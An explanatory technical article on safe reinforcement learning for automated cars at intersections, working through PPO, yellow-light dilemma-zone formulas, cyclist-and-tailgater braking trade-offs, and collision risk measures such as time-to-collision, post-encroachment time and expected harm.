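# Safe reinforcement learning for driving through intersections shared with cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers

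## The intersection as a problem for a planner that learns

An automated car's motion planner turns a description of the scene into a path and a speed, or directly into steering and acceleration. Engineers can write a planner by hand, train it on recordings of human drivers, or use reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that danger to people stay within stated limits. This requirement is hard to meet at city intersections, because a car there meets cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers at the same time, and a manoeuvre that protects one of them can endanger another. Most of the published results come from simulators that give the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so they are a different kind of evidence from the crash records of driverless cars in service.

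An automated car has to turn left at a city junction in a country where traffic keeps right. Oncoming cars have priority over it. A cyclist is coming through from the far side, a little behind the last oncoming car. A pedestrian stands at the kerb of the street the car is turning into. The driver behind has closed to within a metre or two. The automated car is called the ego vehicle, the usual term for the vehicle whose planner is under discussion.

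Engineers usually divide the work of automated driving into four jobs. Perception turns camera, radar and laser signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, for example whether to go ahead of the cyclist, creep forward or wait. Control converts the plan into steering angle, throttle and brake. The boundaries between these jobs differ from system to system. In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained planners for a junction much like this one, with a single neural network doing both planning and control. The network receives present positions and velocities but no separate forecast, so during training it has to learn whatever anticipation the crossing requires.

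### Why intersections are hard

On a motorway, most vehicles near the ego vehicle are heading the same way at similar speeds. At a junction the paths cross, so two road users can need the same few square metres at the same time. Traffic law only partly determines who goes first. A pedestrian with priority may still wait until the car visibly slows, an oncoming driver may hang back to let a left-turning car through, and a driver may creep forward to signal that they want to go. An automated car has to judge when to go, because always yielding blocks the junction and going at the wrong moment can cause a collision.

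Other people's intentions are also hidden from the planner. Lian and colleagues included this uncertainty in their test by simulating a cyclist who stands still until the ego vehicle is 25 metres away and then does one of three things at random. In 40 percent of cases the cyclist rushes across against a red light at 5 to 7 metres per second, and in 30 percent the cyclist yields. In the remaining 30 percent the cyclist slows as if to yield, pauses for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and then crosses, so at first this cyclist looks the same as one who is yielding.

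Road users at an intersection also differ in mass, speed and how closely they follow the rules. A car weighs about fifteen times as much as a cyclist and bicycle together, and a collision that dents its bumper can kill the cyclist. Speeds range from walking pace to that of a car catching the end of a green light. Outright rule-breaking may matter less than expected. In fatal or serious collisions involving a cyclist, British police officers recorded "ineffective observation" for 64 percent of the other vehicles and 51 percent of the cyclists, but an illegal turn or a disregarded sign or signal for only 5 and 8 percent respectively. These figures, from the cyclist factsheet in *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), cover all roads and reflect the officers' opinions.

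The same factsheet places 52 percent of cyclists' serious injuries between 2020 and 2024 at junctions. The companion factsheet in *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) gives 47 percent for pedestrians. The cyclist figure is probably too low, because the factsheet seems to count injuries at roundabouts as away from junctions. *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2024) attributed 12 percent of cyclists' serious injuries to roundabouts. The newer edition has no row for roundabouts, and its share for places away from any junction is 11 percentage points higher.

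A smaller share of deaths than of injuries happens at junctions. In Britain, junctions account for 37 percent of deaths in both groups. In the United States, only 18 percent of the pedestrians who died in 2024 were at an intersection, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Speed probably explains much of the gap, since turning cars are slow. People are still often hurt in left turns like the one in the example. NHTSA's *Nonmotorist Crashes in the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) estimates that 10.5 percent of the pedestrians in its crashes were crossing a street that a left-turning driver was entering. That estimate is based on 25 investigated cases.

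### Reinforcement learning on the left turn

Reinforcement learning requires the intersection to be described as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The planner never receives the probability rule, so it has to learn by acting and observing what follows.

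The state is a list of numbers. The planners that Lian and colleagues trained receive three groups of them, with positions measured along and across the route and not by compass direction:

| Part of the state | What it contains | In the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Own motion | Sideways distance from the intended path, forward speed, sideways speed, heading error | The ego vehicle, creeping into the junction |
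| Each nearby road user | Whether one is present, its type (such as pedestrian, two-wheeler or vehicle), relative position and relative velocity | The cyclist, the pedestrian, the oncoming cars, the driver behind |
| Map | Distance and heading error at several points ahead on the lane's centre line | The curve into the side street |

This list leaves out glances, hand signals and the colour of the traffic light, though the simulated junction has signals. The left turn also breaks the Markov assumption that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next. A cyclist who has slowed down ten metres away produces the same numbers whether they are about to stop or half a second from sprinting, and the list doesn't record how long the pause has lasted. Strictly, this is a partially observable problem, and the planner has to treat the difference between the two cyclists as random.

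An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. The policy is a neural network that learns to map states to actions. For each number, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the number is drawn at random from that curve. This randomness lets the car learn by trial and error. Sometimes it brakes or goes slightly earlier than the network's best guess, and the result shows whether that was an improvement. An episode is one attempt at the crossing, from the approach until the car reaches its destination or crashes.

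The reward defines what the designers want the planner to do. Lian and colleagues give it 100 points for reaching the destination and deduct 100 for a collision. At each step, the planner also earns up to 3 points for staying near a target speed and loses points for standing still, drifting from the path or getting into risky positions. Counting only the two largest terms, a policy that arrives half the time and crashes half the time averages zero. The danger such a policy poses to cyclists is one reason to remove risk from the reward and treat it as a separate cost with its own limit.

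Discounting multiplies a future reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. The simulation runs at 20 steps a second. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a 100-point collision penalty two seconds away counts as about 67 points now, and one five seconds away counts as about 37. γ therefore determines how far ahead a crash begins to influence the driving.

A state's value is the sum of the discounted rewards that the current policy can expect from that state onward. A second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates this value. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it turns out than the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting in the middle of the junction has a value of 60. The car pulls forward and earns 1 point for speed, but the cyclist keeps coming, and the new state has a value of only 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, the one-step advantage is 1 + 0.99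 × 20 − 60, or about −39, and training should make pulling forward in that state less likely. In practice the calculation also includes many later steps, with decreasing weight.

How much less likely is a delicate matter. One bad experience with one cyclist should not leave a car that never turns left. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the standard answer and the base of many of the planners in this field. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed that each update maximise

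$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

θ is the weights of the policy network, and Â is the estimated advantage of the action at step t. The ratio r is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so it starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. Ê is an average over the batch of recorded steps.

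If braking had an advantage of +10, making it 20 percent more likely would raise the score from 10 to 12. Making it 50 percent more likely would still give 12, so a larger change brings no further gain. For the ill-judged pull forward, with an advantage of −39, the score stops improving once the action is 20 percent less likely. If an update makes that action more likely instead, the minimum in the formula leaves the loss uncapped.

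Training then repeats a cycle. The car drives for a batch of steps with the current policy, and the algorithm estimates the advantages, makes several passes over the batch to improve the policy, and discards the batch. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.82 with ε at 0.2. Without any limit on the update it was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because performance collapsed on one task. Clipping makes learning stable but does not limit what the car may do in the junction, so a policy can change in small steps and still end up driving dangerously. In tests by Lian and colleagues, plain PPO crashed in 44 percent of episodes after training, mostly into the cyclist. Their junction is deliberately hostile, with a car one metre behind and another alongside, so the figure does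 not apply to ordinary streets.

### Planning by rules and planning by imitation

A rule-based planner encodes its designers' decisions as rules that people can read. For a left turn, the rules might require the car to yield to oncoming traffic, enter only when the gap exceeds a set number of seconds, and stop for anyone on the crossing. When the planner fails, an engineer can find the rule responsible and change it, which is a real advantage before a regulator or a court. However, rules that are sound separately can conflict. Waiting for a larger gap may no longer be right if the car is already standing in the junction when the light changes, nor braking for a cyclist if the driver behind has left no room to stop. Each such case needs an exception, and the exceptions interact. Negotiation is even harder to write as rules, because how far the car should creep forward depends on how the other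 party responds.

Imitation learning replaces hand-written rules with recordings of human drivers. Engineers train a network to do what the human did in each recorded state, and it also picks up courtesies and hesitations that nobody could put into a rule. But the network learns only from states that humans reached. If it starts a turn half a metre wide, it is in a position that few recordings contain, so its next action is less reliable and the errors compound. This is called distribution shift. Good drivers also seldom get into near-collisions, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one.

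A planner that learns by trial and error makes mistakes in training and has to recover from them. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), reinforcement learning copes better with new situations than imitation learning does, but it often suffers from too little exposure to diverse driving scenes, which is less common in imitation learning. At an intersection, this weakness may well outweigh the advantage, because recordings of real streets capture the varied behaviour of real cyclists. The cyclist that Lian and colleagues simulated has only three patterns of behaviour, so a planner trained with it can become very good at handling those three without encountering any others.

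### Why the practice happens in a simulator

A planner can't learn from the collision penalty until its car has collided, and at the start of training it steers almost at random. Lian and colleagues trained for four million steps. If each step is one tick of their simulation, that is about 56 hours of driving, or some 13,000 attempts at a 15-second crossing. If plain PPO had crashed throughout training at its final rate of 44 percent, it would have had nearly 6,000 collisions. Training in a simulator avoids real collisions and also makes rare situations common. A cyclist who feigns yielding may appear once in months of real driving, but appears in three out of ten episodes in their simulation, and the junction resets after each episode.

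Lian and colleagues list as a limitation that their planners take exact positions and velocities from the simulator, with no sensor noise and nobody hidden from view. On a real street, a parked van can hide a pedestrian at the kerb until the car is halfway through its turn. British police record failing to look more often than any other fault in serious collisions with cyclists, and a planner trained with perfect information has no opportunity to make that mistake.

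## Dilemma zones: from the yellow light to threats from several sides

A car approaching a junction can reach a position where every available manoeuvre breaks some safety requirement. Researchers in automated driving call this a dilemma zone, a term from traffic engineering, where it has a narrower meaning and an exact formula. It helps to start with the narrower case, because the formula shows how much of the problem faster reactions could solve.

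### The yellow light

The definition goes back to a ticket that Robert Herman, who led traffic research at General Motors, got for running a red light. He came to work furious with the police officer, and Gazis recalled in *The Origins of Traffic Theory* (2002) that colleagues took up his complaint and found some merit in it. Traffic law generally let a driver who could not stop continue through yellow, but most ordinances also forbade anyone to be inside the intersection on red. Where the road was wide and the yellow short, some drivers could not obey both rules.

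*The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, 1960) described a driver who, when the light turns yellow, can neither stop safely or comfortably nor get completely through the intersection before red. This happens when the driver is closer to the intersection than the distance needed to stop, but farther away than the greatest distance from which they could clear it in time.

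The first is the distance needed to stop. While the driver reacts, for a time δ, the car travels on at speed v and covers vδ. It then brakes at a steady rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2 and adds v²/2a:

$$X_{\text{stop}} = v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The other is the greatest distance from which the car can still clear. At constant speed it covers vτ during a yellow of length τ. Its rear bumper has to leave the far side in that time, so the width of the intersection plus the length of the car, together W, come off the total:

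$$X_{\text{clear}} = v\tau - W$$

*Characterize Dynamic Dilemma Zone and Minimize its Effect at Signalized Intersections* (Wei, 2008) sets out the 1960 formula in full, including its term for a driver who speeds up. When the stopping distance is longer than the clearing distance, a car between the two is in the dilemma zone.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs 15 + 37.5 = 52.5 metres to stop if the driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3 m/s². If the yellow lasts 3 seconds and the car must travel 20 metres past the stop line to clear the intersection, it can clear before red only from within 45 − 20 = 25 metres of the line. The dilemma zone, where the driver can neither stop in time nor clear before red, is therefore 27.5 metres long. A driver 40 metres from the line when the light turns yellow would stop 12.5 metres beyond it. At constant speed, the car would leave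 the intersection 1 second after the light turned red. Accelerating at 2 m/s² after the reaction time would gain only 4 metres by the end of the yellow, and the car would be travelling at 19 m/s.

The zone also depends on what counts as acceptable braking. The same driver could stop at the line by braking at 4.5 m/s², which is unpleasant but well within what a car can do on a dry road. With emergency braking of 8 m/s², the zone shrinks to about 4 metres.

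A longer yellow removes the dilemma zone. Setting the two distances equal gives a minimum yellow of δ + v/2a + W/v, or 4.8 seconds in this example. In a later paper, Gazis confirmed that using the 1960 formula to time the yellow for a car at the speed limit can eliminate the dilemma. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) credits well-timed yellow intervals with 36 to 50 percent less red-light running and 8 to 14 percent fewer crashes.

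### Option zones and undecided drivers

Lengthening the yellow can create an option zone, a stretch of road where a driver can either stop in time or clear the intersection. With a 6-second yellow, the car in the example can clear from 70 metres away and needs 52.5 metres to stop, so its option zone lies between those distances. Two drivers in the zone can choose differently. If the one in front stops and the one behind expected both to go, the result is a rear-end collision. Komol, Pinnow and colleagues note in *A Review on Drivers' Red Light Running Behaviour Predictions* that these collisions often cause minor injuries such as whiplash, while the right-angle crashes caused by running a red light tend to be worse.

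A second tradition defines the dilemma zone by what drivers do. In 1977 the engineer Charles Zegeer defined it as the stretch of road where between 10 and 90 percent of drivers choose to stop. Thirty years later, according to Wei, a review by Urbanik and Coonce named the two concepts Type I, where a driver can neither stop nor clear the intersection, and Type II, where drivers are undecided, whether or not they have a workable choice. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) notes that both definitions are still in use and cites an estimate that the Type II zone lies between 5.5 and 2.5 seconds' travel from the stop line.

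Some writers, including Komol and colleagues, mistakenly call the Type II zone the option zone. At 15 m/s, the Type II zone runs from about 82 to 37 metres before the line, but with the 3-second yellow there is no option zone. Drivers between 52.5 and 37.5 metres from the line hesitate although neither stopping nor continuing works, and those further back hesitate although only stopping works.

*Investigating Personalized Driving Behaviors in Dilemma Zones* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment that shows how much drivers differ. Four volunteers each drove 30 approaches in a simulator that turned the light yellow while they were in the Type II zone. One chose to go in 70 percent of the runs, two in 50 percent and one in 23 percent. The same driver could also decide differently in similar situations. Four people cannot represent drivers in general, but the spread suggests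 that it is hard to predict whether an unfamiliar driver ahead will stop at a yellow light.

### What automation removes

An automated car can react faster than a person and can apply the same rule every time. We can see how far this helps by changing the example in two ways. First, we require only that the car reach the stop line before red, which it can do if it is within 45 metres of the line when yellow begins. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) tests driving systems against a rule of this kind, where a car may enter the intersection on yellow but must leave before cross traffic gets a green light. Second, we cut the reaction time to 0.2 seconds, which reduces the stopping distance to 40.5 metres.

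| Length of the Type I zone | 1 s reaction | 0.2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The car must be clear of the intersection by red | 27.5 m | 15.5 m |
| The car must only reach the stop line by red | 7.5 m | None; either choice works from 40.5 to 45 m |

The zone disappears only when both changes apply. The change of rule shortens it by 20 metres, and the faster reaction shortens it by 12. The more lenient rule also requires all directions to stay red for at least 1.3 seconds, because a car crossing the line at the last moment needs that long to get clear.

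Even a car with no reaction time needs room to brake. *Polling-systems-based Autonomous Vehicle Coordination in Traffic Intersections with No Traffic Signals* (2016) derives the yellow time for such cars as v/2a plus the time to cross, which comes to 3.8 seconds here. Automation removes most of the reaction distance and the disagreement between drivers, but it doesn't change the braking distance, the width of the road, the timing of the light or the human driver in the car behind.

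Test data from a real automated vehicle support the point about consistency. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) analyses 119 encounters with a yellow light. The car stopped all 98 times when it was at least 1.93 seconds from the line at its current speed, and drove on all 21 times when it was 1.64 seconds away or less. The study's criteria accept either choice between 0.83 and 4.8 seconds, so the car had a wide option zone and always divided it at about the same place. When the light turned yellow with the car less than 6 seconds from the line, braking started 0.2 to 0.8 seconds closer to the line, which suggests that the 0.2 seconds in the example is optimistic. The car also ended every stop 0.4 to 1.6 metres past the line, where people walk at some junctions.

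### Putting the amber decision into a reward

A reinforcement learning planner has to learn its stopping rule from its reward. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) designed such a reward in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*. Their planner controls only acceleration, between −4 and +2 m/s², on a straight path through the junction. It observes its own speed, the gap and relative speed to any car in front, the distance to the stop line and the colour of the light.

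When the light turns amber, the reward function compares the distance d to the line with a comfortable stopping distance, calculated with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s². If there is room to stop, the simulator places an imaginary stationary car at the line. The planner then earns its usual reward for keeping a proper gap and comes to a halt behind nothing. Traffic modellers have used this device for years; it appears in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008). If there is no room to stop comfortably, the planner loses points for braking:

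$$f = \left(\frac{d}{X_{\text{stop}}}\right)^2 - 1$$

The penalty is close to zero at the edge of the stopping distance and approaches −1 near the line, where braking hard makes the least sense. When the light is red, the imaginary car always stands at the line.

This reward uses only one of the two distances from 1960, the distance the car needs to stop. It ignores how far the car can travel before the light turns red. At 15 m/s, the comfortable stopping distance is 78.75 metres, but the car covers only 45 metres during the study's 3-second amber. Between those distances, the reward discourages braking even though the car cannot reach the line in time without speeding. If the light turns amber when the car is 70 metres from the line and the car holds its speed, it will be 25 metres away when the light turns red but will need 28 metres to stop at full braking.

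The design contains a Type I zone, which the planner has to learn to escape through trial and error. It can do this because the penalty at 70 metres is only about −0.2, and hard braking ends it within half a second as the car slows and its stopping distance shrinks. A collision carries a 50-point penalty, which is a strong incentive to start braking before the imaginary car appears.

Kumar and colleagues trained planners with two standard algorithms, using 95 recorded drives from a street in Athens and 200 simulated ones for the movements of the car in front. In 128 simulated approaches with different starting times and speeds, neither planner ran a red light, and neither hit the car in front when following recorded drivers. The study does not report in how many approaches the planner's car was between 45 and 79 metres from the line when amber began, which would be more informative than the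 total. A separate safety check also applied full braking whenever the gap became too short, so the avoidance of collisions cannot be credited to the planners alone.

The test models the car as a point with no length and ignores the width of the intersection. It includes no pedestrians, cyclists or drivers behind the car.

### A cyclist ahead and a car behind

Drivers entering a roundabout must choose whether to stop or go, as they do at a yellow light. In *Roundabout Dilemma Zone Data Mining and Forecasting with Trajectory Prediction*, Satish, Lu and colleagues (2024) treat each circulating vehicle as a "moving yellow light" for cars about to enter. They apply stopping and passing distances to drone recordings of American roundabouts and compare the time to a collision with the time the entering car needs to stop. Unlike a yellow light, whose timing is fixed once it begins, a circulating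 driver may speed up or leave at the next exit.

In mixed traffic, the threats can come from several people at once. Lian and colleagues use "dilemma zone" for a position in which a cyclist cuts in ahead while another car tailgates from behind or presses in from the side. They built the training scene for their planners around it. The general definition can be written compactly. Let M(s) be the manoeuvres available in state s, let c_k(s, m) measure how badly manoeuvre m does on safety requirement k, and let d_k be the limit for that requirement. The dilemma zone is then

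$$D = \{\, s : \text{for every } m \in M(s) \text{ there is some } k \text{ with } c_k(s,m) > d_k \,\}$$

The yellow light is the special case with two manoeuvres, stopping and going. Under this definition, the zone has no fixed boundary, because stricter limits enlarge it and an extra manoeuvre, such as swerving into an empty lane, can shrink it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when a cyclist blocks its path 8 metres ahead. Another car follows 1 metre behind at the same speed, and its driver has not yet reacted. If the ego vehicle brakes at a m/s², it reaches the cyclist at √(100 − 16a) m/s, and the follower hits its rear bumper at a relative speed of √(2a) m/s. Braking at 6 m/s² gives impact speeds of 2 m/s with the cyclist and about 3.5 m/s with the follower. Braking at 2 m/s² gives about 8.2 and 2 m/s. Harder braking therefore makes the collision with the cyclist less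 severe but the rear-end collision more severe.

These figures treat the two collisions separately, which is a serious simplification. At 6 m/s², the follower hits the ego vehicle after about 0.6 seconds and pushes it forward, well before it reaches the cyclist. The last column below estimates the effect of this push, assuming that the cars have equal mass and stay together after the impact, and that only the ego vehicle's brakes slow them.

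| Braking | Follower strikes bumper at | Ego reaches cyclist at, ignoring the push | Ego reaches cyclist at, with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 2.0 m/s | 8.2 m/s | 8.2 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 2.8 m/s | 6.0 m/s | 8.1 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 3.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 4.0 m/s | Stops 1.75 m short | 5.7 m/s |

Braking hard is still better for the cyclist in every row, but by much less than the separate calculation suggests. If the follower brakes at the moment of impact, the result at 6 m/s² falls from 7.0 to about 5.4 m/s. The calculation also assumes that brakes act instantly, that nobody steers and that the cyclist doesn't move along the road. The 1-metre gap at 10 m/s is also extreme, since most tailgaters leave more. Even so, a planner that considers each threat separately would badly misjudge this scene.

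### Moral dilemmas and unavoidable collisions

Discussions of automated cars often turn to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. The mixed-traffic dilemma zone does resemble a moral dilemma in the philosophers' sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains, someone in a moral dilemma is required to do each of two acts and can do each, but cannot do both. The ego vehicle can avoid touching the follower by not braking, or do its best for the cyclist by braking hard. (A driver in a Type I zone is worse off, with neither requirement within reach.)

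The resemblance to the trolley problem is limited, though. In that problem, the outcomes are certain and somebody dies whatever happens. A breach in a dilemma zone may mean uncomfortable braking, a gap shorter than the rules require, or a second spent in the junction on red, and usually nobody is hurt. The planner chooses from a continuous range of braking and steering, without knowing whether the cyclist will stop or the driver behind will start paying attention. It may also have been able to avoid the dilemma, since it was already driving the car ten seconds earlier, whereas the thought experiment starts with the tram out of control.

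A dilemma zone also differs from what roboticists call an "inevitable collision state", in which every possible sequence of controls ends in a crash, given how other road users move. A car at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to stop. If someone steps out 5 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit them at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking. The planner can then only reduce the harm. The driver 40 metres from the yellow light, by contrast, can still stop by braking harder than is comfortable.

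The right description depends on the road surface as well as the geometry. With the cyclist 8 metres ahead and nobody behind, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² stops in time, but it can't on a wet road that limits braking to 6 m/s².

### Speed chosen before the danger appears

A planner that enters a dilemma zone perhaps should have avoided it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and the planner chooses its speed before the light changes or the cyclist moves. By this argument, most dilemma zones result from an earlier choice of speed, and a planner that approaches slowly enough will rarely have to choose between two bad options.

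The yellow light example supports this only in part. If the car only has to reach the line before red, a driver with a 1-second reaction time avoids the dilemma zone at any speed up to 12 m/s. If the car must be clear of the intersection by red, slowing down doesn't help enough, because a slower car takes longer to cross. The shortest yellow that eliminates the zone is then 4.65 seconds, at an approach speed of about 11 m/s. A 3-second yellow therefore creates a dilemma zone at every approach speed, which is the fault of whoever timed the signal.

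Approaching more slowly lets the ego vehicle avoid the cyclist but doesn't prevent the tailgater from hitting it. At 7 m/s, the ego vehicle can stop within 8 metres by braking at just over 3 m/s². The follower still hits it at about 2.5 m/s, because the impact speed depends on the gap and the braking, not on the speed at which both cars were travelling. Slowing down earlier might persuade the driver behind to drop back, but that driver ultimately sets the gap.

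The hardest test is a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the car hits them at about 9 m/s (33 km/h) if it was travelling at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops with more than 4 metres to spare. The speed the planner had already chosen makes more difference than anything it does after the pedestrian appears, so the argument looks right in this case.

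It becomes harder to apply when the pedestrian steps out later. To stop in time, the car must be doing no more than about 18 km/h with 3 metres' warning, or about 9 km/h with 1 metre. Guaranteeing that no hidden pedestrian is ever hit would mean passing every parked van at little more than a jogging pace. Moving over also helps. An extra metre between car and van keeps a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s in view for another two-thirds of a second before they reach the car's path, and at 30 km/h the car travels about 5.6 metres in that time. Designers still have to decide how likely a pedestrian must be before the car slows down. Settling the claim about "most" dilemma zones would also take a count of real cases.

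Learning to slow down in time is also difficult because the planner must give up speed when nothing dangerous is in sight, and an ordinary reward gives it little reason to do so. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one pass in a thousand, and slowing down would prevent every collision. The collision penalty that Lian and colleagues use is about 67 points from two seconds away, so slowing down gains less than 0.07 points per pass on average. It loses 2 points if it reduces the speed reward by just a tenth of a point at each step for one second. A planner trained on those terms will learn to drive past the van at full speed. One approach, which Lian and colleagues credit to Rezaee and others, instead trains the planner to maximise a pessimistic estimate of its future reward, so that the possibility of a hidden pedestrian counts for more than its average effect.

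## How danger is measured: collisions, near misses and harm

Collisions are the clearest sign that a planner is dangerous, but a good planner has few of them, even in a simulation designed to cause them. Researchers therefore also measure how narrowly road users missed each other and how badly someone would have been hurt. These measures often give different results for the same event, so a planner that does well on one may do poorly on another.

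### A cyclist crossing ahead

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 15 metres from the point where a cyclist's path crosses its own. The cyclist is riding at 5 m/s, is 6 metres from that point, and has to ride 2 metres beyond it to get clear. If neither changes speed, the cyclist is in the way from 1.2 to 1.6 seconds from now. The car arrives at 1.5 seconds, so they collide. (This ignores the lengths of both vehicles.)

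Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users touch if both keep their present motion:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{D}{\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert}$$

Here v_i and v_j are the velocities of the two road users, and D is the gap between their outlines along the direction of the relative velocity. If they would miss each other, TTC is infinite. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses this two-dimensional form because the older one, gap divided by closing speed, suits only cars following each other in a lane. In the example, TTC is 1.5 seconds.

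A small change in the cyclist's speed can make TTC infinite. At 5.4 m/s, the cyclist would clear the car's path 0.02 seconds before the car arrived, and TTC would jump from 1.5 seconds to infinity. TTC is also infinite throughout when a car overtakes a cyclist with a hand's breadth to spare, because their paths never meet. The assumption of constant motion also becomes less reliable over longer periods. *HERMES* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which TTC performed worse beyond about two seconds.

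Required deceleration is the gentlest steady braking that avoids contact. If the car has speed v and distance d to go, and the cyclist gets clear at time t_c, it is

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{2\,(v\,t_c - d)}{t_c^2}$$

In the example this is 2 × (16 − 15) / 1.6², or about 0.8 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. This assumes the cyclist keeps moving. To stop before the crossing point whatever the cyclist does, the car has to brake at v²/2d, or 3.3 m/s². If the car waits one second before braking, the gentlest braking that still avoids contact rises from 0.8 to 5.6 m/s². Neither formula accounts for a wet road or a tailgater.

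Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the next one entering it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second enters}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

Analysts can measure PET directly from recorded tracks, as *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) points out, whereas TTC depends on a prediction. However, PET can be calculated only after the encounter ends. It also requires a known collision area, according to *PRISMA* (2023), so it does not help with the overtaking car.

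The table runs the encounter four times, with the car braking at a steady rate from the start.

| Car's braking | Lowest TTC | PET | Car's speed at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (collision) | None | 10 m/s |
| 0.8 m/s² | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 8.8 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 1.2 s | 0.2 s | 6.3 m/s |
| 3.25 m/s² | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 1.6 m/s |

A collision count separates only the top row from the rest, even though the car braking at 0.8 m/s² just misses the cyclist's back wheel at more than 30 km/h. TTC hardly distinguishes the two cases with harder braking, because it becomes infinite as soon as the car is slow enough to pass behind the cyclist. PET distinguishes them, but if the car brakes slightly harder than 3.3 m/s², it stops before the cyclist's path and there is no PET until it sets off again. PET also does not account for speed, so passing one second behind a cyclist counts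 the same at walking pace and at 50 km/h.

### Severity and expected harm

None of these measures distinguishes a broken bumper from a death. Expected harm tries to, by multiplying the probability P of a collision with each nearby road user by its severity H and adding up the products:

$$\text{Expected harm} = \sum_i P_i H_i$$

Lian and colleagues use this quantity in training, both as a penalty in the reward and as a running cost. They calculate P from TTC as (1 − TTC/1.5)² and set it to zero when TTC is above 1.5 seconds. In the unbraked encounter, P is therefore 0 at the start, 11 percent one second before impact, and 44 percent half a second before impact. A collision is certain at all three moments if nobody reacts, so P is better understood as a measure of urgency than as a probability.

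For severity, they take the change in the ego vehicle's velocity in the impact:

$$H_i = \frac{m_i}{M + m_i}\,\lVert u - v_i \rVert$$

M and u are the ego vehicle's mass and velocity, and m_i and v_i are the other party's. The part between the double bars is the speed of one party relative to the other, and the fraction is the share of that speed that the ego vehicle absorbs. Crash investigators have good reason to use change of velocity, since it is closely related to the forces on people inside a car. However, the ego vehicle's change of velocity doesn't directly measure the harm to a cyclist it hits.

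The relative speed in the example is 11.2 m/s. If the ego vehicle weighs 1,500 kg and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg, the collision changes the ego vehicle's velocity by 0.7 m/s and the cyclist's by 10.5 m/s. If the ego vehicle hit another 1,500 kg car at the same speeds and angle, its velocity would change by 5.6 m/s. Under the formula, the collision between two cars therefore counts as eight times worse than the one with the cyclist. Lian and colleagues partly make up for this by giving vulnerable road users a higher priority elsewhere in training. A more direct remedy would be to use the change in velocity of whichever road user is less protected.

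An injury-risk curve is a better measure of severity for people outside a car, because it gives the probability of a certain injury at each impact speed. Tefft's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2013) provides a widely used curve, based on American crashes in the 1990s. It estimates an average risk of death of 10 percent at 37 km/h, 25 percent at 51 km/h and 50 percent at 68 km/h. The unbraked car in the example is doing 36 km/h, so a pedestrian in the cyclist's place would have roughly a one in ten chance of dying. Between 37 and 51 km/h, the speed rises by about 40 percent, but the risk of death becomes two and a half times as high. A severity term proportional to speed, like the one above, understates that increase.

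A single curve also leaves out large differences between people and between vehicles. In the crashes that *Realistic Reference for Evaluation of Vehicle Safety Focusing on Pedestrian Head Protection* reconstructs, 83 percent of pedestrians hit by SUVs and people carriers had serious head injuries, against 51 percent of those hit by saloon cars. These shares are probably too high for crashes in general, because minor crashes are seldom reconstructed. The two groups of vehicles may also have been travelling at different speeds. *Are There Any Significant Differences in Terms of Age and Sex* finds in Austrian records that cyclists aged 60 or over had more than twice the odds of serious injury in collisions with cars, but it finds no such difference for pedestrians.

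Injury-risk curves for pedestrians may not apply to cyclists. *A data-mining study on the prediction of head injury in traffic accidents* reports 1,812 simulated head impacts at 20 to 60 km/h, in which peak stress on brain tissue was higher on average for pedestrians than for cyclists. The simulated stresses aren't injury rates, but they suggest that the two groups need separate curves.

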